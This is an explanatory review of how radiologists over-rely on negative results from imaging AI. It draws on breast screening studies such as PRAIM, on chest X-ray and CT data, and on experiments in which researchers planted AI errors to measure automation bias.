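# Over-reliance on negative AI results in medical imaging

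## What does it mean when an imaging AI reports nothing abnormal?

Imaging AI is software that analyses a medical scan, such as a mammogram, a chest X-ray or a CT of the head, and estimates whether it shows signs of disease. Most of its results are negative because most scans show no disease, especially in screening, where programmes X-ray many healthy people to find a few early cancers. A clinician over-relies on a negative result when they accept it and miss disease they would have found by examining the scan themselves.

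Much of the research concerns breast screening. In most European programmes, two radiologists or other trained readers examine each woman's mammograms, which is called double reading. If either suspects cancer, a consensus meeting typically decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Software now plays a large part in this work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The AI system, Vara MG, classed 56.7% of the examinations as normal.

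### From a scan to an all-clear

Vara MG scores each X-ray view with convolutional neural networks, programs that learn visual patterns from labelled examples, in this case mammography images. Another model combines these scores, together with those of any earlier mammograms the woman has had, into one score for the whole examination, from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). One set of models is tuned to miss few cancers, and an examination that scores below a threshold on it is tagged "normal". A second set is tuned to raise few false alarms, and an examination that scores above a threshold on it triggers an alert. The thresholds were calibrated on older data so that about 60% of examinations would be tagged normal and about 1.5% would trigger an alert.

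How much assurance a negative result gives depends on the score threshold, which developers set with different aims. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used software from the company Lunit that scores examinations from 0 to 100. Scores below 40 counted as negative because, at that threshold, the software gives false alarms about as often as an average screening radiologist. Of the 379 women in the test set who received a cancer diagnosis within two years of the mammogram, 118 scored below 40. A negative result at this threshold is therefore a much weaker assurance than one at a threshold meant to miss almost no cancers.

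AI products report negative results in different ways. Vara puts a one-word tag beside the examination in the worklist, where the reader sees it before opening the images. Other products give a number. The software in MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported screening, rates examinations from 1 to 10 (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026, *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*). The trial treated scores from 1 to 7 as low risk, so a 7 was a reassuring result, though it might worry someone new to the scale.

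A missing mark is harder to interpret. Before deep learning, computer-aided detection (CAD) worked mainly by marking suspicious regions, and an image without marks counted as negative. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used a set-up in which marks appeared at scores of 10 and above, but a positive result required a score of 40. An examination that scored 25 therefore had a mark but still counted as negative.

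Triage software, which moves urgent scans up the queue, may show only a blank when it flags nothing. The output of Lunit's chest X-ray triage tool is either "flag" or "(blank)", according to a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) summary hosted by Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy. The tool looks for fluid around the lung and for air that has leaked into the same space, and users can switch the notifications off. A scan with a blank result could therefore still show a lung tumour, which the tool does not look for, and presumably also a collapsed lung if the department has turned that alert off. The same limit applies to head scans. The FDA indications for a trauma triage tool from Annalise name particular findings, including acute subdural and epidural haematoma (bleeding between the brain and the skull), and the absence of a flag is informative only about the named findings.

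When software drafts the radiologist's report, the draft may state that the lungs are clear, or it may not mention the ribs at all. The radiologist can check the statement about the lungs against the image, but has to notice that the ribs are missing from otherwise fluent text.

An imaging AI may flag nothing because it is uncertain about an examination. In the German study, 192,664 examinations, about 42%, received neither tag nor alert because the system was not confident either way. A reader used to software that marks what it finds can easily mistake the lack of a mark for an all-clear. Vara's alert makes this mistake even easier, because it appears only after a reader has dismissed an examination that the software rates as highly suspicious. A reader who dismisses one of the uncertain examinations sees no alert and may well take that as confirmation.

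### Where the reader stands

A reader can see the same negative AI result before, during or after their own reading of the images. In MASAI, readers examined the mammograms first without CAD marks and then with them. Vara's alert also appears only after the reader's first judgement, but its "normal" tag is shown beforehand. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues tested concurrent reading, in which the score and marks are on the screen while the reader decides.

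In other workflows the AI sorts the scans first. Vara's viewer has a worklist tab that shows only "normal" examinations, one after another, for faster reading. In MASAI, two radiologists read the examinations that the AI scored 10 and one radiologist read all the others, so a low-risk woman lost the second reading she would have had under ordinary double reading. When the AI replaces one of the two radiologists, only one person reads each scan. US rules for triage software are more conservative. The regulation, which Innolitics reproduces, describes a device that does not remove cases from the reading queue or point to locations in the image, and it keeps standard care as the default for every patient. The FDA summary of one chest X-ray tool, also reproduced by Innolitics, adds that the device never lowers a study's existing priority. Even so, a scan that keeps its priority will wait longer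 when others move ahead of it.

The most extreme use is rule-out, in which nobody reads a scan that the AI calls normal. Eisemann and colleagues modelled this by treating every "normal" tag as final. Reading work fell by 56.7% in the model, and the estimated cancer detection rate was 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, compared with 17.6% higher when humans read every scan. The estimate subtracts only the cancers that readers had found in scans tagged normal, so it leaves out any that the readers also missed. Outside breast screening, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which software checked 900 people with diabetes for retinal disease without a specialist reviewing its results. The software detected 87.2% of cases, so it wrongly cleared about one in eight people with the disease.

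### The arithmetic of an all-clear

Suppose that 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have cancer. The AI clears 6,000 women, of whom 3 have cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI clears the scan | 3 | 5,997 | 6,000 |
| AI does not clear it | 57 | 3,943 | 4,000 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test detects, here 57 of 60, or 95%. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it correctly calls normal, here 5,997 of 9,940, or about 60%. Calculating either requires knowing which women have the disease. A reader looking at a cleared scan does not have that information and needs to estimate how likely the woman is to be healthy. That probability is the negative predictive value, the share of cleared scans that are free of disease, here 5,997 of 6,000, or 99.95%. Its complement, the false omission rate,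 is the share of cleared scans that contain disease, here 3 of 6,000, or 0.05%.

So the all-clear is correct 99.95% of the time, even though 5% of all the cancers are among the cleared scans. The first figure, the negative predictive value, is so high mainly because cancer is rare. Software that cleared 6,000 women at random would miss about 36 cancers, and its all-clears would still be correct 99.4% of the time. A high negative predictive value is therefore weak evidence that the software is good.

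The same pattern appears in real data. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) applied Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's one-year risk of breast cancer, to 114,229 past screening examinations, 864 of which were followed by a cancer diagnosis within 12 months. With the threshold at 0.05, the model cleared 41,127 examinations, 49 of which had cancer. At 0.20, it cleared 85,220, including 223 with cancer. The negative predictive value fell only from 99.88% to 99.74%, but the share of all cancers that the model cleared rose from under 6% to 26%.

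These proportions also explain why readers learn so little about the misses from experience. In the example, a reader would have to go through 2,000 cleared scans to see one cancer. In the AI-supported group of the German study, clinicians confirmed cancer in 20 of the 154,891 examinations classified as "normal", about one in 7,700. That count includes only women in whom someone suspected a problem.

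Missed cancers also take longer to discover than false alarms. When a reader recalls a healthy woman, further tests usually reveal the mistake within weeks, but when the reader and AI both miss a cancer, no further tests follow. As *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* describes, the disease is found later, either as an interval cancer (one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one) or at a more advanced stage in the next round. Researchers identify such cases through follow-up. Bernstein and colleagues required 12 months of it before they counted a scan as negative, and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues searched a regional cancer registry for diagnoses over two years. A reader has no such record when reading the scan, so cannot distinguish a wrong all-clear they have accepted from a right one, and by the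 time the cancer is found, the woman may be another doctor's patient.

### What "re-examining" a scan can mean

An assurance that a human re-examines scans the AI has cleared can mean four different things: that a reader opens the scan, that the reader searches all of it, that the reader judges what is there independently of the AI's result, or only that the reader has the authority to overturn that result.

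Any of these can be true without the others. Conti and colleagues describe a hypothetical radiologist who opens a scan but doesn't search it carefully. During a busy session, the radiologist sees that the AI has found nothing, signs the report as negative without close review and misses a small mass with spiky edges. The US rule that triage software must leave every case in the queue guarantees only that there will be a scan to open.

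In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) distinguish reduced search from a raised diagnostic threshold. In reduced search, the person fails to look at all the evidence. With a raised threshold, the person sees a doubtful feature but wants stronger signs before acting on it without a prompt from the computer. A reader with a raised threshold may have inspected every part of the mammogram, and making them look longer would not help.

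Readers in the German study could overrule the AI's "normal" classification. In the AI-supported group, 8,032 examinations went to a consensus meeting despite that classification, and 1,905 of those women were recalled for further tests as a result. These figures don't prove that readers exercised independent judgement, because some of the disagreement must have come from readers who didn't know how the AI had classified the examination. For more than half of the women in that group, only one of the two readers used the AI viewer, and the other never saw the classification.

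### Automation bias and omission error

Automation bias means following an automated output when examining the evidence oneself would have led to a better decision. The term comes from aviation research. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This can lead to commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong instruction or warning, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automated system did not point it out. A false all-clear encourages omission errors. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites a report that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

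Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that isolates the omission error. Eighty students carried out simulated flight tasks that included 100 events requiring a response. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events but failed to announce six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their other instruments were always accurate. The aided group missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for the unaided group. Over all 100 events, however, the aided group did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84. An aid can thus improve overall performance and still cause misses that would not otherwise occur. The aided students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at 81% when it was 94%, so blind faith does not explain the misses. Competing demands may be part of the reason. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*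 (2010), a review of such experiments, finds complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

It can also be rational to look less hard at a scan the AI has cleared. Alberdi and colleagues use the phrase "normative reliance" for the behaviour of people who have correctly learned that no prompt from the software usually means no target, and who therefore spend less of their limited time on scans without prompts. This works well in most cases but fails when the software misses a target.

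Agreement with a correct AI is therefore not evidence of bias. Among the 6,000 cleared women in the example, a reader who examined every scan faultlessly would agree with the AI 5,997 times, while one who signed off every scan without opening it would agree 6,000 times. To tell these readers apart, researchers need scans on which the AI is wrong, and they need to know how comparable readers do on such scans without it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* used this design in another field and found that when the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than a control group that had no software.

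Comparing with unaided readers matters because they miss some cancers too. Radiologists working without Mirai's scores failed to recall 19 of the 49 cancers that it would have cleared at the lower threshold. If the radiologists had seen an all-clear from Mirai and missed the same 19, the misses would have looked like over-reliance, even though the software might not have changed any decisions. They did recall the other 30, so those are the cancers that a reader could miss by trusting Mirai.

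## Do radiologists still examine AI-cleared scans in routine practice?

Radiologists overrule the AI on some of the scans it clears, so they must still examine at least some of them. They may spend less time on a scan when they can see that the AI has cleared it. It is much harder to establish whether they search it as thoroughly as they otherwise would, because most studies of routine practice measure radiologists' reading times or count their decisions without recording where they looked.

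The largest body of evidence is the German screening study described above, known as PRAIM, which Eisemann and colleagues published in January 2025.

### How PRAIM compared readers

The 119 radiologists in PRAIM chose for each examination whether to report it in Vara's viewer, which displays the AI's results, or in their usual software. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers reported it in Vara's viewer, and to the control group if neither did. The AI group had 260,739 women and the control group had 201,079. The AI also scored the control group's mammograms, so the two groups can be compared on the scans it classed as normal. Eisemann and colleagues disclose that Vara funded the study and helped design it, interpret the data and write the paper.

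After statistical adjustment, readers in the AI group found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 in the control group, and recalled about the same number of women. But we can learn little about AI-cleared scans from this result, because only 45 of the 2,881 cancers that clinicians confirmed in the whole study were in scans that the AI classified as normal. Readers could have missed most of those 45 with little effect on the overall detection rate.

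Much of the improvement probably came from Vara's alert about dismissed examinations. Readers saw it 2,233 times and changed their assessment 1,077 times, a little under half. Those second looks led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. If a reader also judges an AI-cleared mammogram normal, no equivalent alert prompts that reader to look again, and the only remaining check is the other reader.

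### Sixteen seconds

Readers in the AI group spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal", 30 seconds on those with neither tag nor alert, and 99 seconds on those that set off the alert. A screening examination in Germany consists of four X-ray images, so 16 seconds allows about four seconds per image.

Radiologists read screening mammograms quickly even without AI. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, analysed 438,484 readings from the Norwegian programme, which uses double reading, and found a median reading time of 25 seconds. In the reader experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the mean was 21 seconds without AI and 13 seconds with it, though timing stopped when the reader decided whether to flag the examination, and there were no earlier mammograms to compare.

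Mean reading times also give a different impression from medians. In PRAIM, German readers spent a mean of 39 seconds on normal-tagged examinations and 67 seconds on all others. The Norwegian mean was 41 seconds, after Hovda and colleagues excluded readings longer than ten minutes, which they assumed had been interrupted. By this measure, German readers spent about as long on AI-cleared scans as Norwegian readers spent on all scans. The two programmes may have timed readings differently, so neither the mean nor the median comparison should carry much weight.

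PRAIM cannot show whether the tag caused the difference between 16 and 30 seconds. The AI clears the scans that look least suspicious, and these probably take less time anyway because there is little to enlarge, compare or describe. To isolate the tag's effect, researchers would need to know how long readers spend on the same kind of scan without seeing the tag, but Eisemann and colleagues had no technical means of recording reading times in the control group. The 99 seconds for alert cases are even harder to interpret, since they presumably include the time a reader spent responding to the alert.

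*The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2023) compared how long radiologists took to read chest X-rays with and without access to AI results. Eleven radiologists at a South Korean hospital did their ordinary reporting for four months in 2021. Software from Lunit analysed every X-ray, but the researchers hid its results in September and November and made them available in October and December. The final analysis included 18,680 X-rays.

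| AI result | Mean reading time, result hidden | Mean reading time, result available |
|---|---|---|
| No abnormality | 13.1 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| Any abnormality | 18.4 seconds | 18.6 seconds |

Radiologists spent about 17% less time on AI-cleared X-rays when they could see the AI's result. Their reading of other X-rays hardly changed.

In the months when the AI's results were hidden, the radiologists still read the X-rays it had cleared 5.4 seconds faster than the rest. When they could see the results, the gap was 7.8 seconds, so about two-thirds of it did not depend on seeing an all-clear. If mammography is similar, a large part of the difference between 16 and 30 seconds in PRAIM would exist without the tag.

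One weakness of the Korean study is that the X-rays the AI cleared may have differed a little between the months when its results were available and the other months. The AI cleared 62.6% of the X-rays in the months with results and 55.5% in the others, possibly because radiologists used the scores in the worklist to pick easier cases. Another weakness is that the logs do not record whether a radiologist looked at the AI's result, which was on a second image behind the X-ray. In *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence*, radiologists at the same hospital estimated that they used the AI's results for 82.5% of chest X-rays.

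A shorter reading is not necessarily less thorough. The study measured the time from when a radiologist opened the X-ray until they transcribed the report, so the two seconds saved could have come from searching less, deciding sooner or spending less time on the wording. Shin and colleagues suggest that radiologists reported normal X-rays with more confidence after seeing the AI's result. This would be harmless if the radiologists had already searched the image and the AI only settled their doubts, but the researchers did not check the accuracy of the reports.

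AI does not always speed up the reading of normal X-rays. *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* (Kim et al., 2022) measured reading times in a health-screening population before and after Lunit's software was introduced. The median rose from 14 to 19 seconds, and normal X-rays also took slightly longer. Shin and colleagues think the difference in patients may explain the conflicting results. Health screening involves a higher proportion of normal X-rays than general hospital practice, and radiologists already read those so quickly that AI may save little time.

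### What readers did with the scans the AI had cleared

Readers' decisions are a second source of evidence. If readers accepted the "normal" tag without checking, they would send fewer of the scans the AI called normal to a consensus meeting than readers who worked without the tag. Eisemann and colleagues give the relevant counts as shares of all the women screened, but the table below divides them by the number of scans the AI called normal in each group.

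| Scans the AI called normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Consensus meeting | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Recall | 1,905 (1.23%) | 1,162 (1.08%) |
| Biopsy | 82 (0.05%) | 86 (0.08%) |
| Confirmed cancer | 20 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 (0.23 per 1,000) |

The first two outcomes are reassuring. Readers in the AI group sent tagged scans to consensus about as often as readers in the control group, and women with tagged scans were slightly more likely to be recalled. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may usefully "exploit automation bias" by discouraging readers from recalling healthy women, but the unadjusted figures for tagged scans show no reduction in recalls.

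The AI group had 20 confirmed cancers among its tagged scans, but would have had about 36 at the control group's rate. About 1 in 95 of its recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 1 in 46 in the control group. One possible explanation is that readers only glanced at tagged scans, so they still noticed conspicuous but harmless features but overlooked some subtle cancers. That would reduce the number of cancers found without changing the consensus rate.

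The evidence for that explanation is weak. With so few cancers, chance could account for much of the difference. The AI group's rate was 55% of the control group's by a rough calculation, with a 95% confidence interval from about 31% to just under 100%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats every examination as independent when the same radiologists read thousands of them. The comparison also does not adjust for differences between the women or between the readers.

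The two groups were also not cleanly separated by whether readers saw the tag. In the AI group, many examinations had one reader who never saw it, which would hide some of the harm if the tag made readers careless. A radiologist could see the tag in Vara's worklist and then report the examination in the usual software, so some readers in the control group may have known that the AI had cleared the scan.

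In some cases, readers have examined a scan that the AI tagged as normal and found cancer. Eisemann and colleagues describe a woman whose mammogram the AI classed as normal even though it showed a mass. Both of her readers used Vara's viewer and overruled the AI, and she had an invasive cancer that measured 9 mm before treatment.

The table omits cancers that everyone missed. A lower count in the AI group could mean that readers overlooked more cancers or that there were fewer to find, and only later diagnoses can distinguish the two. Eisemann and colleagues followed women for at least 200 days, which was long enough to complete the records of cancers found at screening but too short to count interval cancers. They planned further analyses after two to three years, but those results do not appear to be out yet, although screening for the study ended in February 2023. Two-year results on interval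 cancers are available from the MASAI trial, according to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

### Why readers switched viewers

Radiologists told Eisemann and colleagues during the study that some of them used the "normal" tag to organise their day. They read all the scans with that tag in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest.

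Radiologists had practical reasons to read doubtful cases in the software their colleagues were using, rather than in Vara's viewer. Readers often mark suspicious areas on a mammogram and discuss the marks at the consensus meeting, but marks made in one viewer did not display properly in another. For part of the study, Vara's viewer also lacked a synchronised zoom, which enlarges all four images at once and helps with suspicious cases. Neither drawback matters much for a scan that the reader expects to be normal.

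This habit put more low-risk women in the AI group. The AI had classed 59.4% of that group's examinations as normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group. Across the study, clinicians confirmed about 14 cancers per 1,000 examinations that the AI had not classed as normal and fewer than 0.2 per 1,000 that it had. If readers in both groups had found cancers at exactly those rates, the AI group's detection rate would still have been about 13% lower because more of its women were at low risk.

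Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with a propensity score, the estimated probability that an examination would be in the AI group given who read it and whether the AI had cleared it. They gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have gone into either group and little to those from readers who almost always, or almost never, used Vara's viewer. The adjustment raised the detection rate in the AI group from 6.4 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and lowered it in the other group from 6.0 to 5.7. They also tested the method on a placebo comparison, where there should have been no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%.

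The correction suits the study's main comparison, but it does not fix the figures for AI-cleared scans, because it treats all of these scans as alike when some look more doubtful than others. Suppose a radiologist opens a tagged scan in Vara's viewer, notices a faint shadow and moves to the usual software to enlarge it. If the second reader also works in the usual software, any cancer counts towards the control group, and the AI group's figure falls even though nobody has missed anything. Eisemann and colleagues do not report switches of this kind, but the reasons radiologists gave for changing viewers would apply here too.

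The switching also shows that some readers treated AI-cleared scans as a separate category of work before looking at any images. A reader who goes through dozens of tagged mammograms in a row knows that nearly all will be normal, and that expectation may affect the search as much as the tag on any one scan. Radiologists were still getting used to the software during the study, and Eisemann and colleagues caution that the radiologists' behaviour may change with experience.

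### What would happen if nobody read them?

Detection barely fell when Eisemann and colleagues simulated leaving every scan tagged "normal" unread. The recall rate was 15.0% lower than the control group's, and the consensus meeting rate was 19.4% lower.

Skipping these scans would have prevented 1,905 recalls in the AI group but missed 20 cancers that readers found. Among the group's other scans, one recall in six led to a cancer diagnosis. These figures help explain why Vara's *PRAIM*, an account on the company's own site, calls the simulated saving "a practical path forward".

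However, the simulation counts only the cancers that readers found in these scans, so its result depends on how carefully they looked. If they had signed off every tagged mammogram without looking, they would have found no cancers and skipping the scans would have appeared harmless, whereas a thorough search might have found more than 20. The result therefore cannot show that human reading adds little, because poor reading would produce the same result. A trial can address this by having people read the scans that the AI would exclude. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a prospective trial of such a workflow by Elías-Cabot and colleagues.

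### Overrides on CT scans

Cases where radiologists overrule the AI are more informative for CT scans, because the disease the AI looks for is much more common among these patients. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) examined records from a US hospital system that, between 2019 and 2022, introduced software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and displays an orange alert. Otherwise the scan keeps its place and receives a grey indicator.

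On average, radiologists agreed with 84% of the software's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. Each radiologist counts equally in the 97% average, however few scans they read. Across all scans, radiologists overruled about 1.8% of the negative results.

Most patients did not have a clot, so near-total agreement does not show that the radiologists deferred to the software. They diagnosed an embolism in about 10.5% of scans. In 8.9% the software had found one too, and in the remaining 1.6% it had found nothing. So roughly one in seven of the clots they diagnosed was on a scan the software had cleared. They could hardly have reported those clots without examining the scans. Nobody independently reread the scans that both the radiologists and the software had called negative, so the number of clots the radiologists overlooked is unknown.

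Radiologists may have been wrong to overrule some of the software's negative results. Of the patients whose negative result was overruled, 48 had another scan within 30 days, and in 54% of these cases the radiologist and the software agreed that the second scan showed no clot. However, this is a small sample, and treatment may have dissolved some of the clots before the second scan.

Radiologists overruled 2% to 3% of negative AI results throughout a five-year period. That rate should have fallen if they had gradually stopped checking these results. The rate at which they rejected positive results did fall, from about 30% to 12% over the first two years, which Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say could reflect either learning or automation bias. Radiologists overruled negative results about as often at night (1.7%) as by day (1.8%), so there is no sign that they deferred more to the AI on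 the night shift.

The average hides some change over the period. The median radiologist's override rate fell sharply, while the rates of the few who disagreed most often fell at first and then partly recovered. This is weak evidence that radiologists stopped examining the scans, because the median radiologist read only 5.4 of them a month and would be expected to override the AI about once a year. A radiologist with no overrides may have examined every scan with care.

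Timing is another reason to be cautious about treating these overrides as resistance to an all-clear. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of the software's alerts arrived after they had opened the scan. If negative results were just as slow, radiologists must have begun many of these readings without knowing what the software had found. An all-clear that arrives halfway through a reading is less likely to shorten the search than a tag in the worklist, which radiologists can see before they start.

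*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study of bleeding inside the skull, reports an even more favourable result, with radiologists diagnosing all 45 haemorrhages that the AI had missed. This is strong evidence that they were examining AI-cleared scans, at least for emergency patients, whose doctors have a reason to suspect a bleed. Staying vigilant is harder in screening, where disease is much rarer.

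### What the viewer logs leave out

All of these studies give only indirect evidence about whether readers searched the whole scan. PRAIM's reading times show that readers spent some time on the AI-cleared mammograms, but not whether they looked at all four images or enlarged any of them. The timings from the Korean hospital have the same limitation, because they would be identical for a radiologist who studied an X-ray for ten seconds and one who glanced at it and spent the rest of that time on the report.

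Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had unusually detailed records, including how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the software's picture of a suspected clot. But the software produces this picture only when it reports a clot, so the cursor data do not show how radiologists handled negative results. The average time from order to diagnosis, 3.6 hours before the software and 3.7 hours with it, does not show this either, because it includes the time a patient waited for the scan and the time the scan waited for a reader.

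Some studies do not establish when readers examined the scans that the AI had wrongly cleared. *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (2024), a systematic review, discusses two studies of software that moves head scans with suspected bleeding up the queue. Neither study made clear whether scans on which the software missed a haemorrhage had waited significantly longer, or whether any delay had harmed patients.

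A CT viewer could log whether the radiologist scrolled through all the slices, and a mammography viewer could log whether each image appeared at full size. None of the studies above reports such a measure. Such logs would show only that an image was on the screen. Researchers need eye tracking to find out where on the image the radiologist looked, and for now it is used mainly in laboratory experiments.

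## How often do readers miss disease when the AI wrongly reports none?

In an experiment published in July 2026, when breast screening readers could see the AI's output, they missed about twice as many of the cancers it had overlooked as they did when reading alone. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the UK's National Health Service (NHS) screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms with software from Lunit, which marked every region that it scored at 10 or more out of 100.

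The researchers deliberately chose many mammograms on which the software was wrong. Of the 60 mammograms, 40 showed cancer. The software had marked the cancer correctly in 26 of these and missed it in 14. It had also placed false marks on 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI (ten cancers) and 39% with it (five or six). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology news report, gives the p-value for this difference as 0.002. If the test compared each reader's two results, as the paired design suggests, this is the lowest p-value possible with ten readers, and all ten must have done worse with AI.

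### Fewer recalls, right and wrong

Readers raised fewer false alarms on the 14 healthy mammograms with false AI marks when they saw the marks than when they read without them. Median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie shows one normal mammogram on which the software placed three marks, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall on it without AI, and only two did with AI.

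Readers therefore recalled fewer women with AI in both groups of cases, which complicates the main result. They may have paid attention to the scores as well as the marks. A score of 35 could be mildly reassuring to someone who knows the scale, and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues counted anything below 40 from the same company's software as negative. If so, readers were following the AI both when they dismissed its low-scoring marks and when they passed over an unmarked cancer.

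The readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, which would explain some of the drop in sensitivity without any effect from the AI. The design cannot rule this out, because all ten readers did the AI round second. If half of them had started with AI, the researchers could have separated its effect from that of repetition. The 26 cancers that the software marked correctly offer a partial check, since general reluctance should lower sensitivity on those too, whereas reliance on the AI should not.

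Memory is a less likely explanation for the drop. Readers who recognised a mammogram from six weeks earlier would tend to repeat their first decision, which would reduce the difference between the rounds.

### How much did readers' gaze change?

Eye trackers recorded the readers' fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. On mammograms with a cancer that the software had missed, readers made 0.47 fixations per second without AI and 0.44 with it. This is a relative drop of about 6%, compared with 45% for sensitivity. Over 25 seconds, the median reading time for mammograms without marks, the difference is less than one fixation.

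A change this small could explain the missed cancers only if the lost fixations would have landed on them. That is possible, because a rate for the whole examination doesn't show which areas the reader stopped looking at. It also doesn't show whether the reader spent less time on the examination. The measure seems to miss much of the reader's looking, too. Half a fixation per second, each lasting about half a second, covers only a quarter of the reading time, and people searching an image normally move their eyes several times a second. AuntMinnie describes the cameras as recording maintained gaze over specific areas, so brief glances probably didn't count.

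Taib and colleagues attribute the undetected cancers to reduced search effort, in comments from the paper quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. The fixation rate only modestly supports this. A raised diagnostic threshold, where readers see the cancer but dismiss it, would fit the figures at least as well. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers would need to know how long each reader looked at each cancer they missed.

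A second gaze measurement, the average length of a fixation, fell from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, but published accounts disagree about which mammograms this applies to. AuntMinnie reports the fall for the missed cancers, and Pesapane repeats this in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* Taib and colleagues' own conference abstract reports it for the mammograms with false marks. Hall's quotation from the journal paper agrees with the abstract, describing "a quicker, more superficial review of FP [false positive] prompts". The abstract is almost certainly correct, so the small fall in fixation rate is the only reported change in gaze on the missed cancers.

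### A missed cancer is not always an all-clear

The AI may have marked the wrong place on some of the 14 mammograms with missed cancers. If software overlooks a tumour in one breast and marks harmless tissue in the other, the case still counts as a false negative. Taib and colleagues refer to cases in which the AI "failed to highlight the correct area", which could mean either that it marked nothing or that it marked the wrong place. Since the software displayed marks at scores as low as 10, and put false ones on 14 of the 20 healthy mammograms, it probably misplaced some on the cancer cases too.

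A reader who sees no marks on an image may conclude that there is nothing to find. A misplaced mark could cause a miss in a different way, because it draws the reader's attention to the wrong spot, and the reader may feel that the work is done after dismissing it. The fall from 71% to 39% applies to cancers that the software failed to mark, so the effect could be larger or smaller when the software marks nothing at all.

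### Earlier experiments with planted errors

Two experiments from 2023 avoided this ambiguity by using a sham AI. It gave one overall verdict on each case, and the researchers chose which verdicts would be wrong.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked six radiologists to decide from 90 chest radiographs whether patients needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the radiographs showed lung cancer. Each radiologist read all 90 four times, with at least a month between sessions. The first session had no AI. In the others, each image carried the label "Normal" or "Abnormal", which the experimenter also read aloud. The label was wrong for 12 images: four cancers labelled normal and eight healthy patients labelled abnormal.

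The researchers varied two features of the sham AI. Radiologists believed that its results would be deleted after one session but kept on file after the other two. In the final session, a box also outlined the suspicious region on every image labelled abnormal.

| Session | Misses on the four cancers labelled normal (95% confidence interval) | False alarms on the eight healthy patients labelled abnormal |
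|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% (0.4–16.0%) | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% (21.5–46.9%) | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% (17.7–38.1%) | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% (9.4–39.6%) | 80.5% |

The radiologists almost never missed these four cancers when they read without AI, but they missed between a fifth and a third of them when the AI wrongly labeled the image "Normal."

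These percentages rest on very few readings. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had doubted the cover story, which left five people reading four cancers, or 20 readings per session. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model, which is why 2.7% doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 20. Unusually, all six radiologists also co-wrote the paper, though they learned about the deception only after the last session.

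In this experiment, radiologists missed more cancers labelled normal and ordered more unnecessary scans for healthy patients labelled abnormal, so a general reluctance to call anything suspicious cannot explain the results. This makes it more plausible that the AI also caused much of the drop that Taib and colleagues found. The two experiments' results differ on false alarms, perhaps because a plain "Abnormal" is harder to dismiss than a mark with a low score beside it.

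The comparison between sessions is less informative because the session with boxes always came last. Radiologists missed fewer of the four mislabelled cancers in that session than in the equivalent session without boxes (p = 0.04), although none of these cancers ever had a box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images, which left radiologists more capacity to search the supposedly normal ones. Practice would explain the improvement equally well, since the radiologists were seeing the images for the fourth time. Deleting the AI's results made no statistically significant difference to misses (p = 0.13).

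When the labels were correct, radiologists were more accurate with them than without AI.

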